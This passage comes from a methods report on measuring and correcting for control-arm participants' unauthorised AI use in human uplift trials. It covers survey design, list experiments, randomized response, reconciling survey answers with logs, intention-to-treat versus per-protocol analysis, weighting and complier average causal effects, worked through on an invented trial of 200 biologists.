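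The best evidence on whether scientists disclose AI use comes from journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts from manuscripts submitted to ten cancer journals in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* article saying that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI, although the publisher required disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers many fields and found disclosures in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023. It estimates that in early 2025, about 40 papers contained AI writing for each one that disclosed it.

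Most of these journals allow AI help with writing, so the authors were hiding or overlooking something permitted. They also had to disclose it publicly, and He and Bu suggest that some feared for their reputations. A scientist in a control arm can answer confidentially, which should make honesty easier, but if she used AI, she would be admitting to breaking a rule.

### Writing a better question

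Survey results can depend heavily on the questions. The San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that surveys of US workers find 35% to 40% using AI on the job, while the main survey of firms finds 5% to 7% of businesses using it. The paper attributes most of the gap to measurement.

A poor question for a control participant would be:

> Did you cheat by using AI during the study?

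It asks her to call herself a cheat, leaves her to decide what counts as AI, and may cover weeks of work. The designers of a student survey described in *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) avoided the word "cheating" because people may be reluctant to apply it to themselves. For the two-day enzyme-ranking task described earlier, a better version might be:

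A questionnaire could ask participants, "Since the last questionnaire, have any of these helped you with the task, or shown you information about it, on any device? Include brief or accidental use." The options could be a chatbot (such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), an AI-written answer on a search page, a coding assistant in an editor or notebook, an AI summary in a database or office program, advice from another person, or none of these. For each one ticked, a follow-up question could ask whether it was for finding facts, choosing variants, writing code, writing the explanation, or something else. The form could also tell participants that their answers will not affect their pay or their place in the study, and that supervisors and graders will not see them.

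At the end of every session, organizers should ask participants whether they used AI, and they should ask again at the start of the next session to cover the evening in between. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues asked in an exit survey, so some participants had to think back over as much as eight weeks. Frequent questions may also discourage participants from using AI, a welcome effect in a control arm.

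The promise about pay has to be true, and the consent form should repeat it, because the Prolific result shows that a promise in the question itself may not be enough. Participants may also find it easier to be honest with someone who has no power over them. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt over AI use, trained undergraduates interviewed 19 computing students for this reason. In a trial, an outside statistician could collect the answers under participant codes and pass them only to the reviewers who classify AI use. With six controls, organizers can't promise much anonymity, but they can keep the answers from anyone who supervises, pays or grades the participants.

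Both arms should get the same questionnaire, partly because the treatment arm's answers show how well participants remember their AI use. Treatment participants have no reason to hide their use of the assigned chatbot, so if its logs show that 20 people used it on a given day and only 16 of them say so, about a fifth of users forgot or misunderstood the question. Controls will probably report their AI use no more accurately, since they may also have a reason to hide it.

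### List experiments and randomized response

Two survey methods let people admit AI use without revealing it individually. In a list experiment, half of the participants see a few harmless statements, such as "I watched a video about the task", and report only how many are true. The other half see the same list with a statement about AI use added. Then:

> estimated share using AI = average count with the AI statement − average count without it

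Suppose 40 controls see the short list and report 56 true statements in total, an average of 1.40. Another 40 see the longer list and report 62, an average of 1.55. The difference between the averages gives an estimate that 15% used AI. But answers to the harmless statements also vary by chance, and if three more people in the second group had watched a video, the estimate would be 22.5%.

Sehgal and colleagues reduced this noise with a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the AI statement appears in one of them. Among 1,996 Prolific workers, an estimated 14.2% had ever used AI on a study, not significantly different from the 11.3% who said so when asked directly. Secrecy only makes a difference for people who remember using AI and want to hide it, so this result also suggests that forgetting was a larger problem than fear of admitting it.

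In randomized response, chance gives each participant an excuse for saying yes. Each control privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she used AI. One-sixth of answers will be a forced "yes" on average and two-thirds will be truthful, so:

> estimated share using AI = (share answering yes − 1/6) ÷ 2/3

If 20 of 75 controls (26.7%) say yes, the estimated share who used AI is 15%. Only the participant knows whether her "yes" came from the die. Some honest people still dislike giving a "yes" that looks like a confession, and if they say "no" instead, the estimate will be too low.

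Both methods are too noisy for most uplift trials, because a trial with 50 to 150 people has only about 25 to 75 controls. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error when 15% of controls used AI and everyone follows the instructions. The last row scales up the margin that Sehgal and colleagues obtained.

| Method | 25 controls | 75 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±14 points | ±8 points |
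| Randomized response | ±26 points | ±15 points |
| Double list experiment | ±40 points | ±23 points |

If 15% of 75 controls used AI, a list experiment could easily produce an estimate of zero or 30%. A direct question would find about 7.5% if half of the users lied, but the list experiment would usually be further off. Randomized response would do about as well as the direct question with 75 controls and worse with 25. Neither indirect method identifies who used AI, so reviewers can't compare the answers with a participant's logs. A careful direct question is the better choice for a single trial. Indirect methods make more sense for a large survey of life scientists, or for answers pooled across several trials.

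### Correcting for imperfect reports

Analysts can correct the reported share if they have some idea of how accurate the answers are. Sensitivity is the share of AI users who report their use, and specificity is the share of non-users who correctly report none. The correction is:

> true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the Active Site exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls (5.3%) reported using AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. If only half of users admitted it and nobody reported use falsely, the survey's sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity is 1, so the true share is 0.053 ÷ 0.5, or about 10.5%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 26%. If only a quarter admitted it, the true share is about 21%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 52%.

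These two admission rates are plausible but come from other settings. Slightly under half of suspected AI users on Mechanical Turk admitted it, and under a quarter did among authors in the cancer journals. The Active Site controls were novices whom staff supervised in person, so their true rate could be quite different. If 21% of them had used AI and gained as much from it as people with full access, the planned gap of 21.6 points between the arms would have shrunk to about 17. Undercounting the controls' AI use also makes the difference in use between the arms look too large, which leads to an underestimate of how much AI helps people who follow their assignment.

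A few false reports can matter just as much when use is rare. If half of users admit using AI but 2% of non-users wrongly report it, the corrected share of users falls from 10.5% to 6.8%. If 5% of non-users wrongly report it, the share falls below 1%, because their mistakes would account for nearly all four reports. For example, a biologist might tick "AI" because she used a permitted structure predictor. Naming the tools in the question prevents most such mistakes, and asking what each tool was used for should catch many of the rest.

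### Combining answers with logs

Surveys and logs often disagree, and neither is reliable enough to fully correct the other. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), automated classifiers, behavioral signs and self-reports gave different rates of AI use in an experiment that asked online workers not to use AI.

Organizers can start by comparing the two records for each person. Suppose reviewers of a trial with 76 controls find:

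| | Reported AI use | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Logs show AI use | 3 | 3 |
| Logs show none | 4 | 66 |

Ten people, or 13% of the arm, reported using AI or had logs that pointed to it. If all 10 cases are confirmed on review, that is the minimum number of users. Three of the six people with logged use admitted it, which gives a rough idea of how honest the answers were. If half of all users admitted it, the seven who reported use imply a total of 14 users, or 18%.

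That estimate is sound only if people whose AI use the logs missed were as likely to admit it as everyone else. Someone who used a phone to avoid the logs will probably deny it, in which case the true number is higher. But if one of the three people who denied using AI was logged only because an editor contacted its server automatically, then three of five real users admitted it and the estimate drops to about 12. The calculation also uses very few people. Three admissions out of six are consistent with a true admission rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, so the total could be little more than the 10 already found or over half of the arm.

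Statistical models that estimate the accuracy of both records at once don't remove this problem. A table like the one above gives only three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns: the true share of users, and the sensitivity and specificity of each record. Adding the treatment arm gives enough numbers only if the records are equally accurate in both arms. They probably aren't, because treatment participants are allowed to use AI and have no reason to hide it.

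Organizers should therefore report a range, with the assumptions behind it. In this example, they could give 13% as the minimum, 18% if half of users admitted using AI, and 37% if only a quarter did. They should also check whether the trial's conclusion would still hold at the highest figure.

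## Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Once reviewers have classified who used AI, analysts can keep every participant in the assigned arm, drop those who broke the rules, or regroup everyone by what they used. In the invented trial below, the same data give uplift estimates from 14 to almost 30 percentage points, depending on this choice. Dropping the rule-breakers can create an error about as large as the one it removes.

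### Deciding what to estimate

An estimand is the exact effect a trial aims to estimate, including how analysts will handle departures from the assigned condition. The usual guide to choosing one is FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of a guideline written by drug regulators and companies through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It tells researchers to specify the treatments, the population, the outcome and how they will summarize the difference.

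They also have to plan for "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists at all. A control participant's use of a chatbot is one of these. Graders can still score her work, but the score no longer shows what she can do without AI. The ICH guideline offers five strategies for such events:

| Strategy | What analysts do about a control participant who uses AI |
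|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count her result as it stands |
| Hypothetical | Estimate how she would have done without AI |
| Composite variable | Make AI use part of the outcome, for example by counting it as a failure |
| While on treatment | Score only the work she did before using AI |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect only among people of a certain type, such as those who would follow either assignment |

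The composite strategy makes sense when the event is itself a bad outcome, such as a patient's death. In an uplift trial, it would count a control participant who used a chatbot as a failure even if she could have finished without it, which would exaggerate uplift. Scoring only the work done before any AI use requires saved drafts and gives some controls less time than the treatment arm. The other three strategies are more useful for uplift trials.

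The hypothetical strategy comes closest to answering the safety question of what AI adds compared with no AI, but organizers have to specify which hypothetical they mean. The FDA warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Similarly, "if controls had not used AI" could describe people who got stuck and had no chatbot to ask, or people who never got stuck. Organizers of uplift trials almost always mean people who had no chatbot.

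Researchers can also use different strategies for different events. For example, they might accept the results of controls who glimpsed an AI overview and apply the hypothetical strategy only to chatbot use.

Hong and colleagues followed the ICH guideline in the Active Site trial. Their main estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of participants who completed the core tasks. They used a treatment policy strategy for any breach of the protocol, so control participants who used AI still counted as controls in the main result.

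### What intention-to-treat analysis protects

Intention-to-treat analysis compares participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of which tools they used. It estimates the effect of giving people the model when some controls use their own AI tools anyway. Organizers who plan to use this analysis have to keep grading controls who break the rules, because sending them home would leave gaps in the data.

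The main strength of intention-to-treat analysis is that it preserves the benefit of random assignment. Once a trial starts, participants decide whether to cheat, ignore the model or follow the rules, and people who make different choices may also differ in skill or patience. Those differences don't bias a comparison of whole arms, because each arm contains the same mix of people, apart from chance.

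If AI doesn't help at all, intention-to-treat analysis should find a difference of about zero, however many controls used AI. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and Hernán, 2019) describes an exception. When participants know their assignment, that knowledge can change how they behave, as when controls become discouraged because they weren't given the AI.

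### Why the answer may be too low

Contamination usually makes the intention-to-treat result smaller than the effect of AI compared with none, and Cruces and colleagues call their estimates "conservative" for this reason. The word is fair for a productivity study, where the main danger is claiming too much for the technology, but not for a safety trial, where an estimate that is too low makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is the more serious error.

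Medical researchers have the same problem when they study harms. Murray and colleagues discuss the Women's Health Initiative, which randomly assigned women to hormone therapy or a placebo. After six years, 58% of the hormone arm and 62% of the placebo arm were still taking what they had been assigned. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the therapy raised the rate of breast cancer by 25%. The estimated increase was 68% if women followed their assigned treatment throughout. Over eight years, the added risk was 0.83 percentage points by intention-to-treat and 1.44 points with continuous use. Murray and colleagues argue that women who saw only the 25% figure could reasonably complain that nobody had fully informed them.

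A developer hoping to show that its model adds little is like a company running a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one. Running such a trial carelessly can favor the result the company wants. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials* (Morgan et al., 2025) describes the common concern that poor adherence will make the arms artificially similar. Some statisticians recommend per-protocol analysis instead, but Morgan et al. object that those statisticians overlook the bias it can introduce.

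The intention-to-treat result also depends on how well researchers enforced the trial's rules. Two trials of the same model in similar scientists could find different intention-to-treat effects because one had better supervision, and both could be correct. The intention-to-treat effect is the right one to use for a release decision only if the controls used AI about as much as people outside the trial do, and a trial that forbids AI gives no reason to expect that.

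### An invented trial of 200 biologists

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 biologists to each arm, and each arm contains three types of people. Always-takers would use AI in either arm, compliers would use it if assigned to it but not otherwise, and never-takers would not use it in either arm. The example leaves out chance, so both arms have the same mix of types and every group succeeds at exactly its expected rate.

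| Type | People per arm | Successes in control arm | Successes in treatment arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Compliers | 70 | 21 (30%) | 35 (50%) |
| Never-takers | 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 51 |

AI raises the compliers' success rate by 20 points. The intention-to-treat estimate is 14 points (51 successes against 37), which is the 20-point effect multiplied by the 70-point difference in AI use between the arms. Always-takers succeed at the same rate in both arms, as do never-takers, so neither group contributes to the estimate.

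The analysts don't know anyone's type, only which arm each person was in, whether she used AI (assuming perfect records) and whether she succeeded. Suppose they drop the 20 controls who used AI because they think those controls spoiled the comparison. Of the other 80 controls, 23 succeeded, or 28.8%, so the gap between the arms grows to about 22 points.

The per-protocol estimate overstates the effect on compliers because the analysts removed the 20 strongest people from the control arm but left 20 equally strong people in the treatment arm. They can't remove those 20 because they can't distinguish always-takers in the treatment arm from compliers who used the model as instructed.

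A per-protocol analysis compares only participants who followed the rules of their arm, so it also drops the 10 treated participants who never used the model. The remaining 90 had 49 successes, or 54.4%, and the gap becomes about 26 points. This extra exclusion makes the error worse because it removes the weakest participants from the treatment arm but keeps the 10 never-takers in the control arm, who followed the rules.

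An as-treated analysis ignores assignment and compares everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't. The 110 users succeeded 57.3% of the time and the 90 non-users 27.8%, a gap of almost 30 percentage points. The users include all 40 always-takers and the non-users include all 20 never-takers, so the analysis attributes much of the difference in ability to AI.

All three errors arise because always-takers and never-takers differ in ability from compliers. The errors would reverse if the rule-breakers were instead weak scientists who turned to AI because they were struggling, and always-takers succeeded only 20% of the time even with its help, with everything else unchanged.

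| Analysis | Rule-breakers are the strongest | Rule-breakers are among the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 14.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Dropping only controls who used AI | 22.3 points | 12.3 points |
| Per-protocol | 25.7 points | 14.6 points |
| As-treated | 29.5 points | 11.3 points |
| True effect on compliers | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |

If the weaker controls are the ones who used AI, dropping them leaves equally weak people in the treatment arm, which makes the model look less helpful than it is. Only the intention-to-treat result is the same whether weaker or stronger controls used AI. It is still lower than the effect on compliers, but the gap depends on how many controls used AI, not on how able they were.

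If the rule-breakers are weak, intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis also give similar estimates, 14.0 and 14.6 points, but both are more than 5 points too low. The original ICH guideline treated agreement between the two analyses as a reason for more confidence in a trial. The newer guideline puts less weight on the per-protocol set, the participants included in a per-protocol analysis, and FDA notes that the results of such an analysis may not correspond to any relevant estimand.

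Nobody has measured whether biologists who break a no-AI rule tend to be stronger or weaker than their colleagues, so analysts can't assume which direction the error in the per-protocol result goes. In a real trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval around the 14-point result would run from about 0 to 28 points. A bigger sample would narrow that interval but wouldn't reduce the per-protocol error.

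### Adjusting for who broke the rules

*Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (Hernán and Robins, 2017) explains why researchers need to know the effect of following the protocol and why simply dropping participants who deviate from it can bias the estimate. A better method is inverse-probability weighting, in which analysts still drop the controls who used AI but give more weight to similar controls who didn't.

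Suppose everyone in the original version of the invented trial took a biology test before assignment. Among the 100 controls, 36 scored high and 64 scored low:

| Test score | Controls | Used AI | Did not use AI | Successes without AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 16 | 20 | 11 (55%) | 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 |
| Low | 64 | 4 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 64 ÷ 60 = 1.07 |

A high scorer had a 20 in 36 chance of staying away from AI, and her weight is one divided by that chance, or 1.8. Each high scorer who followed the rules therefore counts for herself and 0.8 of a high scorer who didn't. The weighted control arm has about 32.6 successes per 100 people (11 × 1.8 + 12 × 1.07). The treatment arm has 51, so the gap is about 18 points instead of the 22 that analysts get by dropping the same people without weighting.

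This figure estimates the effect of offering the model to people who would otherwise have no AI. It is slightly lower than the 20-point effect on compliers because 10 people in the treatment arm ignored the offer and gained nothing. To estimate the effect if everybody used the model, analysts would have to drop those 10 and weight the treatment arm as well.

In a trial lasting several days, a participant's situation changes, so analysts estimate the chance of AI use separately for each day or session. If a control participant had a 90% chance of not using AI on the first day and an 80% chance on the second, her chance of not using it on either day was 72%, and her weight was 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4.

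The method needs good data on anything that affects both the temptation to use AI and the chance of success. For biologists, organizers might test relevant skills and record years of experience and usual AI use before the trial, then track progress, frustration and whether participants are stuck during it. They have to record these things before a participant uses AI in the trial, because any later progress may be partly due to the chatbot.

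Researchers also have to record these factors often. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects*, by Young, Vatsa and colleagues, warns that medical trials typically measure such factors too rarely, which can bias even a weighted analysis. A survey in the second and eighth weeks of a trial would miss a difficult afternoon that led a participant to use a chatbot. The questionnaires that ask about AI use at the end of each session could also ask whether the participant is stuck.

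Even with excellent records, analysts can't test the assumption behind weighting, because they can't observe how participants who used AI would have done without it. In the example, they have to assume that high scorers who used AI would have done as well without it as the high scorers who followed the rules, and likewise for low scorers. That would be false if the high scorers who used AI were mostly those whose first approach had failed.

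Without that assumption, the data from the invented trial allow a wide range of effects. Of the 20 controls who used AI, 14 succeeded. If all 14 would have succeeded anyway, offering the model adds 14 points compared with no AI. If none of the 20 would have succeeded without AI, it adds 28 points. Both figures assume that AI never turned a success into a failure. Analysts can report this range next to the weighted estimate to show how much depends on the assumption.

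Weighting usually works better than dropping people. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, compared the two in simulated trials modeled on a study of HIV treatment in children. Weighting came closer to the true effect in most scenarios, even when the analysts left out a relevant factor. The exception was an unusual case in which dropping people gave a good answer because two biases happened to cancel out.

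The simulated trials had 200 to 1,000 participants, far more than most uplift trials with experts. Weighting fails if no participant who followed the rules resembles those who broke them. In a control arm of six, the one person who uses AI may also be the only one who has worked with the virus in question, and no weighting of the other five can represent her. In trials that small, preventing AI use is better than trying to adjust for it.

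### What "per-protocol" meant in the Active Site trial

Researchers use "per-protocol" for several different things. Murray and colleagues define the per-protocol effect as the effect of following the assigned treatment as the protocol specifies, and distinguish it from the method used to estimate it. Many trials use "per-protocol" for any analysis that leaves out some participants, whatever the reason, so readers have to check who was left out and why.

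The Active Site trial had a per-protocol set of 128 people, 64 from each arm. Participants had to have used the study's online tools or attended a training event at least once. They also had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeed at all five tasks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues did not require controls to have avoided AI. A control participant who asked a chatbot for help every evening but came to every session would have qualified, as would someone in the treatment arm who only used a search engine.

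This definition matters because the per-protocol set gave the trial's most striking result. In cell culture, 79.7% of the treatment participants in the set succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the controls. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference among everyone assigned (68.8% against 55.3%) was not. The analysis excluded people for poor attendance, not for cheating, so the significant result doesn't show that contamination had hidden an effect. Only 2 of the 13 excluded treatment participants and 2 of the 12 excluded controls had succeeded at cell culture, so excluding them raised the success rate in both arms. It could also have biased the comparison if AI affected who kept coming, although the arms lost almost equal numbers.

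Hong and colleagues handled AI use separately, by checking that their conclusions held without the four controls who reported it. This check has the same flaw as dropping rule-breakers in the invented trial, but excluding four people couldn't have changed the results much. The gap for cell culture was 13.5 points for everyone assigned, and without those four it would have been between about 10 and 16, depending on how many of them had succeeded at the task.

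## Estimating the effect of AI on those who follow their assignment

Analysts can estimate the effect of AI on compliers, who use it only if assigned to it, by dividing the intention-to-treat difference by the difference in AI use between arms. This effect is called the complier average causal effect (CACE). The estimate depends on assumptions, some of which are doubtful in uplift trials.

### Deriving the formula

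In the invented trial of 200 biologists, each arm has 20 always-takers, 70 compliers and 10 never-takers. The always-takers' and never-takers' successes cancel out when analysts subtract one arm from the other, so the whole gap comes from the compliers:

> intention-to-treat difference = share of compliers × CACE

Analysts can't tell who the compliers are, but they can work out how many there are. The AI users in the treatment arm are the always-takers plus the compliers, or 90%. In the control arm they are only the always-takers, or 20%. Subtracting leaves the compliers, so their share equals the difference in use:

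> CACE = intention-to-treat difference ÷ difference in use

In the invented trial, that is 14 ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 20 points, which is the true effect on compliers.

*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) sets out the assumptions that give the ratio this meaning. Economists usually call it the local average treatment effect. *An IV for the RCT* (Sussman and Hayward, 2010) recommends the method to medical researchers under the name "contamination adjusted intention to treat".

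The same subtraction gives the compliers' success rates, which analysts need if a safety threshold is a ratio. All 20 AI users in the control arm are always-takers, and 14 of them succeeded. In the treatment arm, 49 AI users succeeded. About 14 of them must be always-takers, which leaves 35 of the 70 compliers, or 50%. Among controls who didn't use AI, 23 succeeded. About 2 of them were never-takers, which leaves 21 of the 70 compliers, or 30%. AI therefore multiplied the compliers' success rate by 1.67, compared with a ratio of 1.38 between the whole arms.

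### How precise the estimate is

The simplest way to get a confidence interval for the CACE is to divide both ends of the intention-to-treat interval by the difference in use. In the invented trial, the 95% interval of 0.4 to 27.6 points becomes 0.5 to 39.5.

Dividing the intention-to-treat estimate to get the complier average causal effect (CACE) can't make an inconclusive result conclusive. *Using Instrumental Variable (IV) methods to estimate the effect size* illustrates this with a trial of colonoscopy screening. The intention-to-treat interval ran from a 0.11-point reduction in risk to a 0.06-point increase, and the CACE interval ran from a 0.26-point reduction to a 0.14-point increase, so both included zero. The CACE corrects the size of the estimate but doesn't restore the statistical power lost to contamination.

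The estimate becomes unstable when the arms use AI at similar rates. The table assumes a true effect on compliers of 20 points and a margin of error on the intention-to-treat result of 13.6 points throughout.

| Difference in use | Expected intention-to-treat result | 95% interval for the CACE | Change in the CACE from one more success in the treatment arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 14 points | 0.5 to 39.5 | 1.4 points |
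| 30 points | 6 points | −25 to 65 | 3.3 points |
| 10 points | 2 points | −116 to 156 | 10 points |

The last interval is wider than the range of possible effects. Even so, it is too narrow, because it treats the difference in use as exact. With 100 people per arm, a measured difference of 10 points could easily come from a true difference near zero, and dividing by a number near zero can give almost any answer. This hardly matters when the difference is 70 points, and a fuller calculation for the invented trial gives an interval of about 1 to 39. In a trial with six controls, though, one more control using AI changes the difference in use by 17 points.

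### Two-stage least squares

Analysts usually compute the CACE with a regression method called two-stage least squares. In the first stage, they predict each participant's AI use from assigned arm alone, which gives 20% for every control and 90% for everyone in the treatment arm. In the second stage, they fit a line relating success to predicted use. The line rises from 37% success at 20% use to 51% success at 90% use. That is 14 points of success over 70 points of use, so the CACE, the difference between no use and full use, is 20 points.

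Predicted use depends only on the random assignment, so it excludes participants' own choices, which bias an as-treated analysis. DiazOrdaz et al. describe the method as established for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a rubric score, when participants either comply or don't. In a simple trial, it gives the same answer as the division. Its advantage is that analysts can add information from before the trial, such as a biology test score, which can narrow the interval.

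Estimates of this effect need more care if some groups had a better chance than others of being assigned the AI. If virologists have a 50% chance of joining the treatment arm and bioinformaticians have an 80% chance, for example, the analysis has to adjust for specialty. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) shows that the standard regression gives too much weight to groups whose chances were closest to 50-50. The paper reanalyzes a lottery for health insurance in Oregon. In the full sample of 23,441 people, the choice of method made almost no difference. Among 58 people in three-person households, the recommended method estimated that insurance added 4.0 outpatient visits in six months, while the standard one estimated 2.8. Many expert trials are about that small, so it is safer to give everyone the same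 chance of assignment.

### A workplace trial in which controls gained access

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used two-stage least squares to analyze three company experiments with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Microsoft made the largest effort to keep a control group without the tool for a long period. In September 2022, it offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers.

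Only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. By then, developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. Microsoft agreed and ended the experiment early, in April. By January 2024, 64.0% of the control group had adopted Copilot, compared with 75.6% of the treatment group.

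Over the first 29 weeks, before controls had general access, developers in the treatment group completed 3.9% more pull requests (packages of finished code changes), with a standard error of 3.8. The estimate for developers who adopted Copilot because of the offer was 22.2%, with a standard error of 22.0. The ratio of the two estimates implies that Copilot use differed between the groups by an average of only about 18 percentage points. Each estimate is about the same size as its standard error, so the larger one is no better evidence that Copilot helped.

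When Cui and colleagues also included the later months, the Microsoft estimate fell to 10.5%, with a standard error of 24.8. They preferred to give more weight to periods when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, which raised the estimate to 27.4%, cut the standard error to 12.9 and made the result statistically significant. Their main finding, which combined all three companies using the same weighting, was a 26.1% increase with a standard error of 10.3. Without the weighting, the combined estimate was 18.7% and not significant.

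The weighting is reasonable, since months in which both groups use the tool equally provide little information about its effect. But if Copilot improved over time, the weighting changes which effect the study estimates, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Organizers of an uplift trial could use a similar weighting if they grade a separate segment of the task each day and contamination grows during the trial, but they would then learn mostly about the early segments.

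### Checking the assumptions

The estimate requires that participants be assigned to arms at random and that analysts compare the same groups that were randomized. Random assignment is easy, but the second condition fails if control participants leave because they don't want to work without AI. Dividing the difference in results between the arms by the difference in AI use doesn't correct for that.

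One assumption is that assignment affects participants' results only through their use of AI. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* (Swanson, Holme and colleagues, 2015) shows how this could fail, using a Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening. An invitation to be screened might prompt people to look after their health better even if they never attended. The assumption is most believable when participants don't know which arm they are in, which is impossible in an uplift trial.

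Discouragement violates this assumption. Suppose disappointed controls in the invented trial put in less effort, lowering the control group's success rate by 3 points. The intention-to-treat difference rises from 14 points to 17, and the CACE rises from 20 to 24.3. The error grows from 3 points to 4.3 because the CACE divides the intention-to-treat difference by the difference in AI use, which is 70 points here. If the difference in use were only 30 points, the same discouragement would add 10 points to the CACE.

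Training can also violate the assumption that assignment affects results only through use of the AI. If only the treatment arm attends a course on using the model, and the course includes tips on planning experiments, participants may benefit without opening the chatbot. At Accenture, another company in the Copilot study, the treatment group got a training session and managers encouraged their teams to use the tool. The session covered only Copilot, but a manager's attention might make people work harder. The Active Site trial avoided the problem by giving everyone its course on language models before random assignment.

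**The estimate assumes that there are no defiers, people who do the opposite of their assignment.** For example, a biologist might ignore an unfamiliar model that the organizers supply but use her usual chatbot when they tell her not to. De Chaisemartin (2017) warns that if defiers exist, two-stage least squares estimates a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers, which can be very misleading. However, a few defiers cause limited bias. Suppose 5 people in each arm are defiers who gain 40 points from AI, and 75 are compliers who gain 20. With the same rates of use as before, the estimate is 18.6 points instead of 20.

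The CACE estimate also assumes that participants do not influence one another's results. If someone in the treatment arm passes the model's advice to a control, the control's result improves but the records show no AI use. Suppose five of the 100 controls each gain 20 points from such advice. The gap between the arms falls by 1 point while the difference in recorded AI use stays the same, so the CACE is again 18.6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of random assignment to the way participants interact, for instance by assigning whole laboratory groups when colleagues are likely to talk.

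Słoczyński and colleagues note that these assumptions have testable consequences, though applied researchers seldom test them. Apart from chance, the treatment arm should contain at least as many successful AI users as the control arm, and at least as many unsuccessful ones. The reverse should hold for people who didn't use AI. The invented trial passes easily, with 49 successful users in the treatment arm against 14 in the control arm, and 41 unsuccessful users against 6. A failed check means the trial has a problem, but a trial can pass and still have a discouraged control arm.

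### When the arms use different AI tools

The derivation assumed that always-takers do equally well in either arm. That is unlikely in an uplift trial, because always-takers in the treatment arm have the model under test, while those in the control arm have whatever chatbot they can get.

The intention-to-treat difference then mixes two comparisons: the tested model against no AI among compliers, and the tested model against their own chatbots among always-takers. Suppose 80% of always-takers succeed with the tested model and 70% with their own chatbots. The treatment arm now has 53 successes and the control arm still has 37, so the CACE formula gives 16 ÷ 0.70, or 22.9 points, although the effect on compliers is still 20. If the always-takers' own chatbots are better than the tested model, and only 60% succeed with the tested model, the formula gives 17.1.

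Analysts can adjust for this if they guess how the tools compare. They count each control participant who used AI as a fraction of a user, based on how much the participant's chatbot helps compared with the tested model. In the invented trial, if the controls' chatbots help half as much as the tested model, the 20% of controls who used one count as 10%. The calculation also assumes that everyone gains the same amount from a given tool.

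| Help from controls' chatbots, relative to the tested model | Calculation | Estimated effect of the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 ÷ 0.90 | 15.6 points |
| Half as much | 14 ÷ 0.80 | 17.5 points |
| The same | 14 ÷ 0.70 | 20.0 points |
| One and a half times as much | 14 ÷ 0.60 | 23.3 points |

The ordinary formula is the third row. It overcorrects when the controls' tools are weaker and undercorrects when they are stronger.

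The trial's own data can't show which row is right, because a single random assignment can identify the effect of only one treatment, and this trial has two. Organizers could run the tested model and some popular chatbots on the task without human participants and compare their scores. This would be inexpensive, but it would show only how well the models do alone. Adding a third arm with an ordinary chatbot would answer the question directly, though it would require many more biologists.

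An Argentine experiment with an online business task shows how much the choice can matter. Cruces and colleagues reported the effect of access to the AI assistant. They mentioned that random assignment could be used to estimate the effect of use, but did not present that estimate. Among less-educated participants, access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and AI use differed between the arms by about 70 percentage points. The CACE formula divides the first number by the second, which gives an effect of 1.77 standard deviations. But the treatment arm's assistant came loaded with the report that participants had to analyze, and most participants had completed a tutorial on using it. Control participants who used AI had to copy the material into their own chatbots, against the rules and probably in a hurry. If they got no benefit from doing so, the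 right divisor is the 81% of treatment participants who used the assistant, and the effect is 1.53 standard deviations.

The Copilot study has a related problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months into the Microsoft experiment, but Cui and colleagues counted only Copilot as AI use, so any control who wrote code with ChatGPT was recorded as working without AI. The estimate describes what Copilot added to whatever else developers were using, which is useful to a company deciding whether to buy Copilot. An uplift trial meant to compare AI with no AI has to count the use of every chatbot.

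### When use is a matter of degree

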